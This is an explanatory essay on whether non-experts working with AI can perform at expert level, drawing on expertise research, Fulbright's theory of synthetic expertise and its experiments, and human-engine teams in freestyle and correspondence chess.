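# Can a Person Working with AI Perform at Expert Level?

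## What it means for a person with AI to perform like an expert

In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system each do part of the same task. Its supporters see it as a way to raise a person's cognitive performance, meaning how well they can work things out, decide, write or design. The most ambitious hope is that someone with no training in a field could do what an expert does by working with an AI system.

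Suppose a museum's volunteer coordinator, who has never studied statistics, spends an afternoon with a chatbot and gives the director an analysis of why visitor numbers fell. A professional statistician reads it and finds nothing to correct. Nobody can tell from the document alone how much the coordinator contributed or how hard the task was. The chatbot may have produced the whole analysis, so that anyone who pasted in the figures would have got the same result. Or the coordinator may have rejected two bad drafts because she knew that the council had dug up the road outside in May. The task may also have been easy enough that most people could have done it in an afternoon with a spreadsheet.

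### What expertise is

Psychologists mostly define an expert by results. In *The Future of Expertise*, Gobet (2018) defines an expert as anyone whose results are vastly better than those of most people. He distinguishes this from expertise based on reputation, which rests on diplomas, titles and the opinion of others. Someone can be an expert in one sense but not the other. Gobet's example is astrologers, who have plenty of technical knowledge that is useless for prediction. According to *An Introduction to the Second Edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, even people whose peers name them as experts are sometimes no better than novices at tasks central to the field.

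To set a benchmark for "expert level", researchers have to give qualified people the same task and measure how well they do it, rather than rely on job titles. The benchmark means little unless the researchers also report how much time the experts had and whether they could use AI.

Much of what psychologists know about how experts achieve their results comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that world-class players identified good moves much sooner than strong but weaker players, without considering many more moves. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, relates de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe had got further in understanding a position after five seconds than a strong amateur had after fifteen minutes.

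In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from the middle of real games, each with 24 to 26 pieces, and had them rebuild each position from memory. After one five-second look, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

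A better memory in general cannot explain that. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, and remembers a handful of groups, while a beginner has to remember single pieces. Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*, cite an estimate that an expert has about 50,000 items of knowledge, built up over years. Three players is a tiny sample, and the master's 16 pieces fell well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters had typically placed. Chase and Simon attributed the gap mainly to their choice of positions, several of which came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions without that problem, the master placed 81 per cent of the pieces correctly, the club player 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent, which agreed closely with de Groot's figures. The finding about random boards has since needed correction,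 because Gobet reports that a later analysis of many studies found experts ahead on random material too.

Psychologists still disagree about how much of chess skill is recognition and how much is calculating ahead, though both sides accept that experts do both. Chabris and Hearst counted grandmasters' blunders and found 5.02 per 1,000 moves when players had about three minutes a move, and 6.85 when they had under thirty seconds. They took the rise as a sign that calculation matters more than Chase and Simon had allowed. Gobet replied that if calculation were the key, cutting the time sixfold should have raised blunders by more than 36.5 per cent. His objection is reasonable, but he admits that nobody had worked out in advance how large a rise either theory predicts.

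The dispute matters for AI because a machine can do much of the calculating, searching and drafting. But a person needs a store of patterns to notice at a glance that something in the draft is wrong, and a non-expert has not built one.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The hope that a machine could make up for what a person lacks is older than today's AI. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, started from ordinary amplifiers such as the crane. A crane driver can lift a locomotive with a small movement of the hand because coal supplies all the power and the driver only controls its flow.

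Ashby then argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right element from a set of possible ones, and that people can amplify selection in the same indirect way. In one of his examples, the temperature of a water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, and each correction is a choice between raising and lowering it. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 such choices, those 1,000 bring about the year's 36,500 corrections, an amplification of about 36. If intelligence tests measure people's power of selection, as Ashby thought many did, then it should be possible to amplify intellectual power as a crane amplifies muscle.

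According to Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification*, the human's role is to build the machine and choose the criterion of success, while the machine generates the alternatives and selects among them. Fulbright and Walters describe Ashby's scheme as one in which the human does all of the thinking. That is hard to reconcile with Ashby's text, which expressly allows for a machine with greater capacity than its maker.

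In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and step in when something very improbable happened. Computers would do the routine work. His evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. In 1957 he had kept a record of his own working hours, with no other subject. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he spent several hours on calculations to put six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. Licklider conceded that machines would eventually do most of the thinking by themselves, and wrote that the partnership might last 10 or 500 years before then.

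In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, published a framework that treated a person and his language, tools, methods and training as one system. He divided the system's work into processes that the human carries out alone, those that an artefact carries out alone, and composites of the two. Typing a word is a composite because the person chooses the word and moves the fingers, and the typewriter prints it. The human still did the higher-level thinking. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version, included the person's own understanding as well as the answers, defining augmentation of the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as he needs to, and derive solutions.

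Fulbright and Walters argue that the division of labour in which people do the high-level thinking is ending, because artefacts are becoming able to do it too. They use the term "synthetic expertise" for a human-AI pair performing at or above an expert's level, and they also express this threshold as a formula.

### The five conditions of a full test

Augmentation now has a narrower, measurable sense, in which a person working with AI performs better than the same kind of person without AI. Synergy is a stricter standard. It requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and AI alone, meaning an AI system that does the task with no human involvement beyond being given the task. Determining whether the pair reaches expert level requires a separate comparison with the expert benchmark.

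To settle these questions, a researcher needs scores on the same task under five conditions: the non-expert alone, the non-expert with AI, AI alone, the expert alone, and the expert with AI. The following example uses invented scores out of 100 for four tasks.

| Task | Non-expert alone | Non-expert with AI | AI alone | Expert alone | Expert with AI | Finding for the non-expert with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
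| A | 40 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 85 | Augmentation only |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 85 | Augmentation and synergy |
| C | 40 | 82 | 90 | 80 | 88 | Augmentation and expert level |
| D | 40 | 84 | 75 | 80 | 93 | All three |

The non-expert improves from 40 to 60 with AI on both tasks A and B, so a researcher who tested only non-experts would report the same result for each. The tasks differ in how well the AI does alone. The pair beats both of its members on task B, but the AI scores 70 alone on task A. The non-expert's participation therefore lowered the score by ten points, and it would be sensible to leave that task to the AI. The AI also does better alone on task C, where it scores 90 and the pair scores 82. Professionals score 80 on that task, so a newspaper could truthfully report that amateurs with AI had beaten professionals without mentioning that the AI alone had beaten both.

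Synergy always implies augmentation. Reaching expert level also implies it, as long as the benchmark is higher than what the non-expert achieves alone. But synergy and expert level are independent of each other, as tasks B and C show, so a study that establishes one doesn't show whether the other holds.

How an expert performs with AI doesn't affect any of the three findings, but it matters to anyone deciding whom to hire. On task D, the non-expert with AI scores four points higher than the unaided expert. When both use AI, the expert still leads, though the gap shrinks from 40 points to nine.

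The AI-alone score also depends on elicitation, which means getting the best answer an AI system is able to give. A researcher who asks one careless question and records a score of 50 may credit the pair with synergy. A better question would have raised the AI's own score and removed that apparent synergy.

A related term, uplift, is common in AI safety research but is used in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings: any rise in human performance from access to AI, the help that AI might give to people planning harm, and the improvement of one model over an earlier one. The most useful sense for comparing studies is the gain of people given AI over people given only the internet or other ordinary resources. This comparison is demanding because a person with a search engine can already find out a good deal.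 According to the same paper, many capability thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the human baseline had AI, which in the table is the difference between 80 and 93 on task D.

### How researchers measure the gain

If people choose whether to use AI, those who use it may already be more motivated or capable than those who don't. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign who gets access to AI, and those without access form the control group. Because the groups differ only by chance at the start, a difference at the end that is too large to be due to chance is evidence of the effect of having access to AI. The results can still be distorted if people in the control group use a chatbot on their phones, which makes the AI look less useful than it is, or if the developer updates the model halfway through the trial.

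Studies score their tasks on different scales, so reviewers who want to pool them convert each result to a common unit. The usual one is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples:

g = (mean with AI − mean without AI) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

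N is the total number of people in both groups. Suppose 20 non-experts with AI average 60, another 20 without it average 40, and the standard deviation is 25. The raw difference is 0.8 standard deviations, and multiplying it by the correction of about 0.98 gives a g of 0.78. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 78 per cent of those without. That is a large gain, but every one of these people could still fall short of an expert.

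### Expert output and expert knowledge

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as knowledge of a domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. The definition combines knowledge and performance, which used to go together. Someone who repeatedly produced sound statistical analyses almost certainly knew statistics, because there was hardly any other way to do it.

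Rousse and Scapini (2026) argue in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* that novices can now produce expert-level work without years of learning. They compare those years to a ladder and AI to an elevator. They also compare AI to carbon-plated shoes, which make a marathon runner faster without teaching her anything.

The paper's main case is an accountant at a restaurant chain, referred to as Maya. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue-analysis system in Power BI, a data-display program she had never used. With ChatGPT and some help from other professionals in a WhatsApp group, she learned to produce complex code for it, though she didn't understand the code as a trained programmer would. She checks the results against her own Excel reports and the company's accounts, and notices when the AI returns figures for the whole fiscal year instead of the days she asked for.

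One of the two authors led the consulting job the story is based on. Nobody scored Maya's system against a specialist's, so the case cannot show that she reached expert level. Maya was a novice at Power BI, but she could tell the code was wrong because she knew from fifteen years of restaurant accounting what the totals should be. Someone new to both would have had the same code and no way to tell it was wrong.

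The museum director needs a sound analysis, and for that purpose it does not matter what her coordinator has learned. Ashby made a similar point about cranes. The designer of a crane knows that the driver has not become any stronger, while the man on the quay with a locomotive to load finds the amplification real, and Ashby thought both were right. The director is in the position of the man on the quay. The coordinator's missing knowledge starts to matter when the chatbot makes a mistake that only someone who knows statistics would spot, or when the coordinator has to do the next analysis without the chatbot. Researchers can check for learning directly with an unassisted test, which people take without AI. A person's score on such a test may stay at 40 while her score with AI rises to 84.

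## The theory of synthetic expertise and its first tests

Ron Fulbright, of the University of South Carolina Upstate, has developed a theory of how a non-expert and a machine could together function as an expert. He calls the machine partner a "cog", short for cognitive system. A cog is any agent, device or algorithm that can perform, imitate or replace some part of human thinking, and its abilities may be quite narrow.

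### The model of expertise

The theory starts from twelve skills that an expert needs, which Fulbright (2022) lists in *The Expertise Level*. Six come from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1950s classification of learning goals: recall, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Fulbright adds perceiving, acting, learning, teaching and altering one's goals. The twelfth is "extracting", his term for matching a situation to stored knowledge and retrieving what is relevant, much as Chase and Simon thought a chess master does. More complicated activities combine these skills. Predicting, for example, uses recall, analysis, evaluation and application.

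An expert also has fourteen stores of knowledge. Four hold general, domain-specific, common-sense and episodic knowledge (memory of particular experiences). Six hold models of situations, tasks and ways to solve problems, with a general and a domain-specific store for each. The remaining four hold the expert's goals, each goal's current weight, the available actions, and the states of the environment that the expert can tell apart. For example, a plumber has a domain-specific model of how a leaking tap looks and sounds, and a domain-specific task model for removing one.

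The partners in a human-cog pair can divide the twelve skills, as long as together they cover them all. Fulbright and Walters add a thirteenth skill, collaborating, which both partners need. They hold that it makes no difference to the outside world which partner performs each skill.

The museum coordinator and her chatbot fit this description well. The chatbot recalls statistical methods, applies them to the visitor figures and creates a draft, using domain-specific knowledge that she lacks. She provides the goal, the episodic knowledge that the council dug up the road in May, and the evaluation that led her to reject two drafts. The list is useful for identifying who did what, but it doesn't measure how well they did it, so a coordinator who evaluated the drafts badly would still be credited with evaluation.

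### Cognitive work

To say when a pair has reached an expert's level, Fulbright and Walters use a quantity called cognitive work, written W. They add up the work of the person and of every cog involved:

W* = W_hum + ΣW_cog

The pair achieves synthetic expertise when W* is at least W_expert, the work of an expert in that field. The augmentation factor, A⁺ = W_cog ÷ W_hum, is the cog's work divided by the person's. It is zero when the person works alone and above 1 when the cog does more work than the person.

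Suppose the coordinator does 20 units of work, the chatbot does 70, and a statistician working alone would do 80. Then W* is 90, which is enough for synthetic expertise, and the augmentation factor is 3.5.

Fulbright and Walters also describe six levels of augmentation, according to how much of the thinking the cog does.

| Level | Name | What the cog does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No augmentation | Nothing; the person does all the thinking |
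| 1 | Assistive tools | Works as an abacus, a calculator or ordinary software |
| 2 | Low-level cognition | Recognises patterns, classifies and handles speech, while the person makes all high-level decisions |
| 3 | High-level cognition | Understands concepts, criticises and converses in ordinary language |
| 4 | Creative autonomy | Produces new work unsupervised, from a human's inspiration |
| 5 | Artificial intelligence | Everything; the person does no thinking |

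The units in the museum example are invented, and they have to be, because nobody knows how to measure them. The definition appears in *On Measuring Cognition and Cognitive Augmentation* (Fulbright, 2022). It relies on "structural complexity", a measure of how hard it is for people to learn a concept from a set of examples. Cognitive work is the change in complexity between what goes into a process and what comes out, plus the complexity of any intermediate results lost on the way:

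W = |ψ(out) − ψ(in)| + ψ(lost)

If a cog takes in material with a complexity of 50, discards intermediate results worth 10 and produces something with a complexity of 20, it has done 40 units of work. It would also have done 40 units if its output had a complexity of 80. The formula takes the absolute value of the change in complexity, so making material more muddled counts as much as making it clearer by the same amount. Fulbright's second quantity, cognitive gain, keeps the sign, but the condition for synthetic expertise doesn't use it.

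The threshold is also doubtful. Fulbright describes cognitive work as the total effort that goes into a process, but he also says that experts solve problems more efficiently than novices. A beginner who struggles with a problem for an afternoon might therefore do more cognitive work than an expert who solves it in a minute, and under the formula the beginner would have reached expert level.

The augmentation factor has a similar problem, because it depends on where the task begins and ends. Fulbright and Walters give the example of someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the time while busy with something else. They put the augmentation factor below 1 because the person is doing most of the thinking. That is true if the task includes whatever else the person was doing, but if the task is only to find out the time, Siri does nearly all of it.

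Fulbright concedes much of this. He writes that for many years he believed a single measure of cognition was possible, but now thinks it is not. None of the measures he reviews distinguishes easy thinking from hard thinking. In another paper, *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (Fulbright, 2022), he calls his own work-based measures "useless in a practical sense" and proposes measuring results instead.

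### Experiments with a simulated cog

Fulbright proposed measuring cognitive accuracy, the tendency to produce the desired result, and cognitive precision, the tendency to produce nothing else. To test these measures, he gave 46 students a problem from clay-target shooting, in which fragments of the broken targets fall on a field and harm the grass. The students had ten minutes to solve it on the first day of a course on innovation, before any teaching. A third of them got only the problem, a third also got five hints, and a third got ten. The hints were short principles, such as "exclude the source" and "use a disposable object", from a method of invention that draws on millions of patents.

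The students wrote down 128 solutions. Fulbright counted a solution as desired if it changed the target, for example by making it biodegradable. He regarded changing the field or the gun as obvious. Without hints, 27 per cent of solutions changed the target, compared with 40 per cent with five hints and 47 per cent with ten.

Fulbright reports the rise from 27 to 47 per cent as a 74 per cent gain in accuracy. He calculated precision from the misses, which fell from 73 to 53 per cent of solutions, a reduction of 27 per cent (Fulbright and Walters give it as 28). Both figures measure the same change, because every solution that is not a hit is a miss. In Fulbright's own diagram, answers that cluster tightly in the wrong place are precise but not accurate, a result his calculation cannot produce.

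No AI system took part. Fulbright picked the hints to steer students towards the type of solution he had already chosen, so the expertise in the "cog" was largely his own. The study shows that well-chosen hints change what people think of, but he sorted the students' solutions by type and did not score their quality, so we can't tell whether they were any better.

A second experiment, reported in *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles* (Fulbright, 2023), avoids some of these faults by using four puzzles with right answers. Participants had up to an hour and 25 attempts. About 75 per cent of those without help failed, compared with about 37 per cent of those who got a rule for each puzzle and about 25 per cent of those who got a worked example. Fulbright puts the gains in accuracy at 100 per cent with a rule and 200 per cent with an example.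 The first figure looks too low, because a rise in success from about 25 to 63 per cent is a gain of roughly 150 per cent. This experiment also measured precision separately. People without help averaged 18 to 22 attempts at a puzzle, while those with a worked example needed seven or eight.

Fulbright deliberately did not use a real cog, so that neither the system's design nor people's skill in using it would affect the results. That is a sound way to isolate the value of good information. But the help was always relevant and never wrong, so participants did not have to judge whether to accept it.

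### The experiment with ChatGPT

In *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?*, Fulbright and Morrison (2024) tested a real system, ChatGPT 3.5, with students. It is far weaker than the chatbots of 2026, and some of the students had never used it before.

The first task was the clay-target problem again, with 13 students using only ChatGPT and 13 using no internet resource. Each student had to propose three solutions. (The paper gives a total of 96 ideas, but its charts show 47 and 39, which add up to 86.) ChatGPT did not noticeably increase the share of ideas that involved changing the target, as it should have if it raised the students towards the level of professional innovators. Ideas about the field outnumbered ideas about the target by 3.75 to 1 with ChatGPT and by about 3.8 to 1 without it.

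Some students with ChatGPT also proposed educating shooters about gun safety or the environment, as ChatGPT had suggested when given the problem. This does nothing about fragments already on the grass. Fulbright and Morrison say ChatGPT misled the students, and call the effect "negative cognitive augmentation". ChatGPT, which had not been told the intended answer, did not move students toward it at all, although ten hints from someone who knew which answer he wanted had moved students much closer to it on the same problem.

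The second task was to advise an imaginary professor whether to retire at 67 or at 70, given details of her salary, debts, savings, health and plans to travel. Fifteen students used only ChatGPT, and ten used any internet resource except ChatGPT. The task tested uplift in the strict sense, because the comparison group had the ordinary internet. Fulbright and Morrison rated 53 per cent of the answers with ChatGPT as "expert quality", compared with 40 per cent of the others.

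Eight of the fifteen students who used ChatGPT gave expert-quality answers, compared with four of the ten who did not. If ChatGPT had made no difference, a lead at least that large would still have occurred by chance about two times in five. All four students in the other group who gave expert-quality answers had found a retirement calculator online. Fulbright and Morrison suspect that ChatGPT would have looked much better if they had banned calculators. They are probably right, but people planning for retirement can use calculators too.

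"Expert quality" overstates what was measured. An answer received this rating if it included the analysis, meaning the monthly income and spending and how long the savings would last. The rating didn't depend on the recommended age, and a student could have earned it even if all the calculations were wrong. There was also no expert benchmark, because no retirement planner did the same task.

Fulbright and Morrison also tried several other tasks but discarded them because ChatGPT gave a perfect answer to the first prompt. On those tasks, a student with ChatGPT might well have matched an expert, but so would ChatGPT alone. Keeping only tasks that were hard for ChatGPT made a large gain less likely and the student's own contribution more important.

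### What the formula cannot record

The ChatGPT experiment exposed a gap in the theory, which doesn't account for an AI misleading the people who use it. Cognitive work is never negative, so as long as the students work as hard as before, adding ChatGPT can only raise W*. Even the irrelevant ideas about gun safety would add to it. W* could fall only if the students cut back their own work by more than ChatGPT added, whether or not it had misled them.

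Fulbright and Walters also use a measure that can fall, the percentage change in performance. It is ΔP = (P* − P) ÷ P, where P is the person's performance alone and P* is the pair's. The metric, such as quality, time or cost, depends on the field. Other researchers measure augmentation this way. Percentage change would have been the better basis for defining synthetic expertise, comparing the pair's performance with an expert's on the same metric.

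Later researchers have mostly measured performance. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, compare the person and AI's joint performance with that of whichever does better alone. In the earlier invented scores for tasks A and B, the non-expert went from 40 to 60 with AI on both tasks, so ΔP is 50 per cent for each. Di Santi and Florida's index is −14 per cent for task A, because the AI scored 70 alone, and +20 per cent for task B, because the AI scored 50 alone.

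The sum also has no term for how well the person and the AI work together, although collaborating is on Fulbright's list of skills. This omission matters if people differ in this skill, and there is evidence that they do. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with AI, and found that the two abilities were statistically distinct.

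### The democratisation of expertise

Fulbright and Walters predict that people will buy or rent cogs as they now buy apps, and that once those cogs reach level 3 or 4, non-experts will match or surpass experts in virtually any field. They call this the democratisation of expertise. They expect it to disrupt medicine, law and accountancy, but not to eliminate doctors, lawyers and accountants.

ChatGPT 3.5 could already converse in ordinary language, one of the marks of level 3, and anyone could use it. Nearly half of the students who had it still fell short of a lenient standard. Better systems will have raised the share who meet that standard, but other studies suggest that system quality isn't the only thing that matters. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews studies in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers and others in which it widened the gap or did harm.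 Inexperienced sales agents in online retail gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Where the gap narrowed, the AI either supplied expertise that the weaker users lacked or worked on tasks where its output was reliably good. In one of the harmful cases, Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended advice and had to decide for themselves which of it to follow. If that pattern holds, the prediction is too broad, because expertise will spread fastest where users have little to judge.

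The claim that an outside observer need not care which partner performs a skill is much more convincing than the arithmetic and doesn't depend on it. Fulbright and Morrison applied this claim when they gave the same rating to answers students reached with a chatbot and answers they reached with a retirement calculator.

A university awarding a degree, for example, is not an outside observer in this sense, because it wants to know what the student can do and so it matters a great deal who performed the skill. Meena Jha, Stephen Colbran and Ken Purnell of CQUniversity in Australia use the term "synthetic competence" for the appearance of high ability that AI creates, and argue that universities should certify genuine human expertise instead. The claim about outside observers also assumes that one of the partners performed the skill. In the retirement experiment, 13 of the 25 students handed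 in advice without showing how long the professor's money would last.

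## Amateur chess players with engines

Unlike Fulbright's experiments, chess offers an exact measure of performance and real experts to compare with. It also produced the most famous success of human-AI teaming. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against opponents who included computer-assisted grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess.

Chess engines are programs that search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. Players call a team of a human and an engine a "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth.

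### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a PC during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

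Freestyle chess went further and let players consult anyone or anything. The first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament took place in 2005 on the server of the German company ChessBase. Each player had an hour per game plus 15 seconds a move. The favourite was Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version played without human help and finished 24th in the main event, with 3.5 points out of 8. A 32-processor version with some human help finished 16th, but its operators had installed it two days before the event and had not fully tested it.

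ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Only one unaided machine, Dieb Fritz, got that far, and it lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. In one game, Dieb Fritz's pawns got stuck on squares of the same colour as its bishop, which made the bishop weak in an endgame more than twenty moves later. The commentator thought that if Kosyrev's side had planned this, the plan must have been the human's, because engines of the time could not calculate that far ahead.

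The eighth quarter-finalist, a team called ZackS, had won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point. Spectators assumed that a grandmaster was behind it, and some suspected Kasparov. ZackS beat Kosyrev in the semi-final. In the final it beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong human colleague as well as computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) then identified the winners as Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton from New Hampshire. Stephen, a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics, had a US chess rating of about 1,390. Cramton, who coached soccer and a school chess team, was rated 1,685.

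The standard formula for a player's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. Kosyrev was rated 2,542, so without computers Cramton could have expected to score less than one point in 100 games against him. This estimate is rough because US and international ratings are not quite on the same scale.

### How the amateurs chose their moves

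Stephen and Cramton described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work before the tournament. Stephen had already played more than 10,000 engine games on the ChessBase server. The pair used openings they knew well and checked them against statistics in a database of past games.

During a game, Stephen and Cramton first drew up a shortlist, usually of three moves or fewer. Some moves came from their experience of similar positions, and others were ones that the engines agreed on. Stephen then analysed a few lines while Cramton analysed others. When either found something strong, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of different engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They gave no fixed rule for what to do when the evaluations differed, but they said one of their main strengths was knowing in detail how each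 engine evaluated particular kinds of position.

They also said they could work around the "horizon effect". An engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, so it can misjudge a position if the decisive event lies just beyond that limit. A person who suspects this can play the moves out and have the engine search again from the later position.

The third game of the final shows most of their method. Dobrov had surprised them in the first game with an opening he rarely played, so they switched to a variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. Their 16th move, a pawn advance, came from a correspondence game that Stephen had found several months earlier. They were still playing from preparation, so the seconds added for each move had left them with two minutes more than their starting time, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. They later used this extra time to work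 out which plans succeeded in the position.

At move 23, nearly every engine ranked the same quiet pawn move first. Stephen and Cramton moved their queen instead. They reasoned that Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his centre pawns, and that he would now have to put his own queen on a bad square to do it. They won the game, though Stephen thought Dobrov might already have been in a lost position five moves earlier, so the queen move may have made no difference.

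The method worked less well in very complicated positions. In the quarter-final, against an international master with a computer, they could not decide on one critical move in the time they had. They chose badly and were soon close to losing. In the next game they had the advantage, but argued about how to continue and missed the best move.

### Kasparov's conclusion

Kasparov concluded from the result that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

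The tournament supports the first half of this fairly well. ZackS finished ahead of every engine that played alone in the event, which is what synergy requires, at least relative to those engines. A single win in four games decided the final, and equal teams could easily have produced that score. But ZackS had taken 12.5 of 15 points in the two earlier stages, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole run. ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified under another name for the final of the eighth event in the series.

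The second half is much weaker. Nobody recorded how the grandmasters worked, and most of the other teams that qualified were reluctant to discuss their methods. Kasparov inferred that the grandmasters' process was inferior mainly from their loss. ZackS may also have won because of its preparation, or because two people could analyse different lines at once. Titled players took six of the eight quarter-final places, which is hard to explain if process mattered more than chess strength in general.

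The term "weak human" is also misleading. Stephen was a weak chess player, but his 10,000 engine games had given him a lot of practice at the task the tournament set. Like Maya, the accountant who knew what her restaurant's totals should be, he had expertise close to the task, though not the kind people usually associate with it.

The result is easier to explain if playing well with an engine is a separate skill from playing well alone. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, the management researchers Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the two and found that engines replaced traditional chess skills but made new, complementary ones useful. Their evidence is only suggestive because they did not randomly assign players to engines.

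*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) took a more controlled approach by simulating both partners with Maia, a program trained to copy human moves, and Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. Another network learned by trial and error which of the two should choose the move in a given position. It did this better than an expert despite having no chess expertise, which suggests that judging which partner should move is partly separate from knowing chess. Shoresh also found that the team had a high potential for synergy, even though the engine was the far stronger player. However, no person took part, and a human player would have to recognise during a game when to choose the move and when to leave it to the engine.

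Direct tests with people are rare. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026. Only seven evaluated synergy between humans and AI, and none of those involved a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots.

### Freestyle chess as engines improved

The freestyle series ran until 2008, and amateurs continued to do well in it. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician, won the fifth event playing with computer help but no human teammates. His rating was 2,163, which is strong for a club player but far below grandmaster level.

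By 2007, engines needed less human help. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, finished first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament. It finished only sixth in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who had written the leading engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master, according to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). A human-engine team could therefore still beat a powerful engine in 2007, but this team included a strong player and the programmer of an engine.

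Ten years later, an engine won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prize money, and the best centaur came third. That same year, Kasparov said that a centaur with the right operator could still outperform the best engines. A single tournament is too little evidence to refute that claim or to prove his earlier point about process. Better evidence comes from correspondence chess, where strong players have continued to compete using engines for years and have far more time to improve on the engines' moves.

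### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Their games are a good test of whether people can still add something to an engine, because a player who finds better moves than his opponent's engine should win games.

Correspondence chess players used to win many of their games. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023). Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022. Decisive games remained common for some time after engines arrived. In ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, the player in last place lost eight of his 16 games, three of them by default.

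In the final that began in 2015, players had 50 days for every ten moves. ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* lists 13 decisive games out of 136, a draw rate of 90 per cent. The champion, Aleksandr Dronov, won three games and drew 13. Edwards won his own title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

The 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to Dronov's death during the event. Ten players each had a win against Dronov and drew all their other games, so they shared the world title. The same month, ICCF (2025) announced that 13 players had shared first place in another event.

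Engines playing each other can produce far fewer draws. The rate was 47 per cent in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). But a person had chosen the openings, and the engines could hardly depart from them. Organisers pick openings that give one side an edge to make a win more likely, so the lower draw rate doesn't mean that engines play worse without people.

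A high draw rate could mean that people no longer add anything, or that they do but it can't change the result of a chess game. The American correspondence grandmaster Stephen Ham favours the view that chess is a draw with best play and that there are many ways to play it well. Another contributor to the same online discussion, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, doubted that even newer engines could bring the draw rate below 90 per cent against an older engine given eight hours per move. If that is right, a player could draw most games by leaving the engine running and copying its moves. Nobody has tested this by entering an unaided engine in these championships, but on either explanation a stronger human contribution would rarely win a game.

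The federation has started looking for ways around the problem. In November 2025 a contributor to the forum discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* described a trial tournament with imposed openings like those in engine events. Meanwhile, readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* were debating a scoring system that splits a draw's points 3–1 in favour of the side with more material.

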